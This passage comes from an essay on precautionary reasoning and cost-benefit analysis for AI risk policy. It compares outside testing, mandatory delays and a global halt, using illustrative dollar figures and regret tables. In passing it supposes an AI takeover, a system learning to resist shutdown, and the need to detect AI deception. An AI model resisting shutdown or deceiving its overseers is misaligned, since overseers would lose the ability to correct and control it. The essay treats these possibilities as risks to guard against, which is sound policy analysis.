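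Henry Shue, a philosopher who writes on climate change, developed a rule with more conditions. He argued that people should act without waiting for precise probabilities if the possible loss is massive, the danger is likely enough to take seriously, and prevention would not cost too much, given the loss and other urgent needs. A danger meets the second condition only if people understand well how it would cause the loss and can see that the circumstances that trigger it are building up. Greenhouse gases meet this condition because physicists know how they trap heat and can measure them accumulating.

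The risk of an AI takeover partly meets Shue's conditions, since companies are building ever more capable agents, but the case for the later steps of a takeover still rests on argument. Misuse of AI to start an epidemic fits the conditions better, because biologists understand the mechanism. A modest safeguard meets his condition on cost more easily than a halt to AI development does.

Without such conditions, precaution repeats the reasoning of Pascal's wager. The philosopher Neil Manson made this point in 2002 about the crude rule that people should stop any activity that might cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The rule is open to the many-gods objection. Deep cuts in emissions might ruin economies and so lead to nuclear war, so the rule would forbid the cuts as well as the emissions. Unlike Cheney's one percent doctrine, it sets no minimum probability. Manson's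 objection doesn't defeat Shue's version, because the chain of events from emission cuts to nuclear war is merely conceivable, with no well-understood mechanism and no sign that it is under way.

### Policies that suit many estimates

Another approach is to choose policies that do well across many probability estimates, rather than look for the right one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

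Some of Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures fit this description. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. The country should buy better protective equipment and prototype vaccines even if AI never helps anyone build a biological weapon, and they would also be useful if it did.

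A reader replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. This is a fair criticism, because judging policies only by their effects if the risk is negligible builds in a low estimate of the risk. It rules out any burdensome protection, even one that would clearly be worth having if the risk were 5%.

A more even-handed method is to compare regrets. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been. Officials work out the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option with the smallest. This method doesn't require probabilities, but someone has to decide what range of estimates to consider. An advocate can make almost any precaution look wise by adding a far-fetched disaster to one end of the range, so the range needs the same evidence as a probability would.

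### Buying information before an irreversible step

Some uncertainty will shrink with time or testing, and it can be worth paying to keep a choice open until then. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares this to buying an option in a financial market. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later.

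Suppose a company wants to release an AI system that nobody could recall. The release would be worth $500 billion to Americans but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, an expected loss of $340 billion. Releasing it now is therefore worth $160 billion. A test would catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If the company holds back any flagged system, the expected benefit falls to $475 billion and the expected loss to $68 billion, leaving $407 billion. That is $247 billion more than releasing the system now, so the test is worth up to that amount.

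If the chance of disaster were one in a million, a flagged system would still have only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of being dangerous. The expected loss from releasing it would be about $54 billion, far below the $500 billion benefit, so the company would release the system whatever the test result. Information is useless for a decision it cannot change, and in this example the test becomes useless once the chance of disaster falls below about 1 in 110,000.

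The losses from waiting may also be irreversible. Weitzman noted that greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but that money spent on unnecessary clean energy can't be recovered either. Jones cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that finds a case for adopting a transformative technology slowly if its harms cannot be undone. By contrast, Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new AI applications, and favors rules for particular uses. This approach makes sense for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because people can correct the mistake and learn from it, but it makes much less sense for a harm that would kill everyone.

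Some protections have to be started before better information arrives. If inspectors need three years to learn how to track advanced chips, and a danger comes with one year's warning, their training has to begin before the warning. A company must have a way to shut a system down before the system learns to resist. If the decisive evidence is likely to arrive together with the disaster, waiting for it means accepting the risk. Officials can still start early only on protections that take a long time to build, and hold off on restrictions that they could impose quickly.

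### Three policies put to the test

We can compare the rules on three policies: outside testing of frontier models, a short mandatory delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one, and an indefinite global halt to developing more capable AI. The costs below are illustrative and cover only Americans.

- Outside testing costs $2 billion in total.
- One delay of 75 days, the middle of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested, costs $100 billion in postponed benefits.
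- A halt costs $1 trillion a year in lost output. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth $20 trillion today.

The table shows the value of the lives saved minus the cost, at $10 million per life.

| Risk reduction | Outside testing | Short delay | Indefinite global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | +$34 trillion | +$33.9 trillion | +$14 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | +$338 billion | +$240 billion | −$19.7 trillion |
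| 1 in a million | +$1.4 billion | −$96.6 billion | −$20 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | −$2 billion | −$100 billion | −$20 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by at least about 1 in 1.7 million. The delay needs a reduction of at least 1 in 34,000, and the halt needs at least 1 in 170. These thresholds are proportional to the costs, so if testing cost $5 billion, a reduction of one in a million would not justify it.

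The next table compares this result with two of the precautionary rules. The entries for Shue's conditions are judgments, since he did not define an excessive cost in dollars. They also assume that the danger itself is likely enough to meet his second condition.

| Rule | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | All three | Testing and delay | Testing | None |
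| Crude precaution | All three | All three | All three | All three |
| Shue's conditions | Testing and delay, perhaps a halt | Testing and delay | Testing | None |

Crude precaution supports a $20 trillion halt for a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk, so it is Pascalian. The table leaves out Gardiner's rule because that rule applies only when people cannot trust figures like those at the top of the table. When they cannot, the rule would probably support testing and a short delay, since people would give up little. It would probably not support a halt, since people would lose things they care about a great deal.

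Officials who have no idea which of the four risk reductions is right can compare the largest regret each choice could bring. Adopting the delay would waste $100 billion if it reduced the risk by only one in a billion, but rejecting it would lose $33.9 trillion if it would have reduced the risk by 1 in 100. They should therefore adopt the delay, and the same reasoning favors testing. They should reject the halt, because the regret is $20 trillion if they adopt it needlessly and $14 trillion if they wrongly reject it. If the evidence ruled out any reduction above 1 in 100,000, they should reject the delay too, because a reduction of that size is worth $34 billion, less than the delay costs.

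The value of a delay also depends on testing. If testing already caught three-quarters of the dangers that a delay would reveal, the delay's own contribution would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40,000, which is worth $85 billion, less than the delay costs. But a delay without testing might produce no new information.

### Forgone cures and concentrated power

The costs above leave out lives that AI might save. Suppose more capable AI would prevent 100,000 American deaths a year. A 75-day delay would then lead to about 20,500 more deaths, valued at $205 billion. That would bring the delay's total cost to $305 billion, and it would only just pass at a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000. A halt would cost another $1 trillion a year, which would double its total cost to $40 trillion, and it would fail even at 1 in 100. Counting years of life instead of lives would reduce these figures, because medicines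 tend to help older people, who have fewer years left.

The danger of concentrated power is harder to value in dollars. Outside testers would gain some influence over which products reach the market, and an agency that enforced delays could favor the companies it liked. A global halt would require someone to control advanced chips everywhere, possibly for decades, and a government with that power might use it for other ends. If the halt lowered the risk from AI by 1 in 100 but added a 1 in 200 chance of a permanent tyranny that people considered as bad as extinction, the net reduction would be 1 in 200. That reduction would be worth $17 trillion, so the halt would not be worth its original cost of $20 trillion. An unrestricted race could also end in tyranny if one company or country won it, and that would strengthen the case for a halt. The risk reduction in the tables must therefore be net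 of the dangers a policy creates, including the chance that it backfires.

A time limit would make a halt easier to justify. If the halt ended after two years unless governments voted to renew it, each term would cost $2 trillion and would need to lower the risk by about 1 in 1,700. Researchers would have to use the time to produce something, such as a reliable way to detect deception, because a pause that only delayed the same danger by two years would not lower the risk. Governments would also need to decide in advance which findings would end the halt. Otherwise, they could justify each renewal by the size of the feared loss alone.
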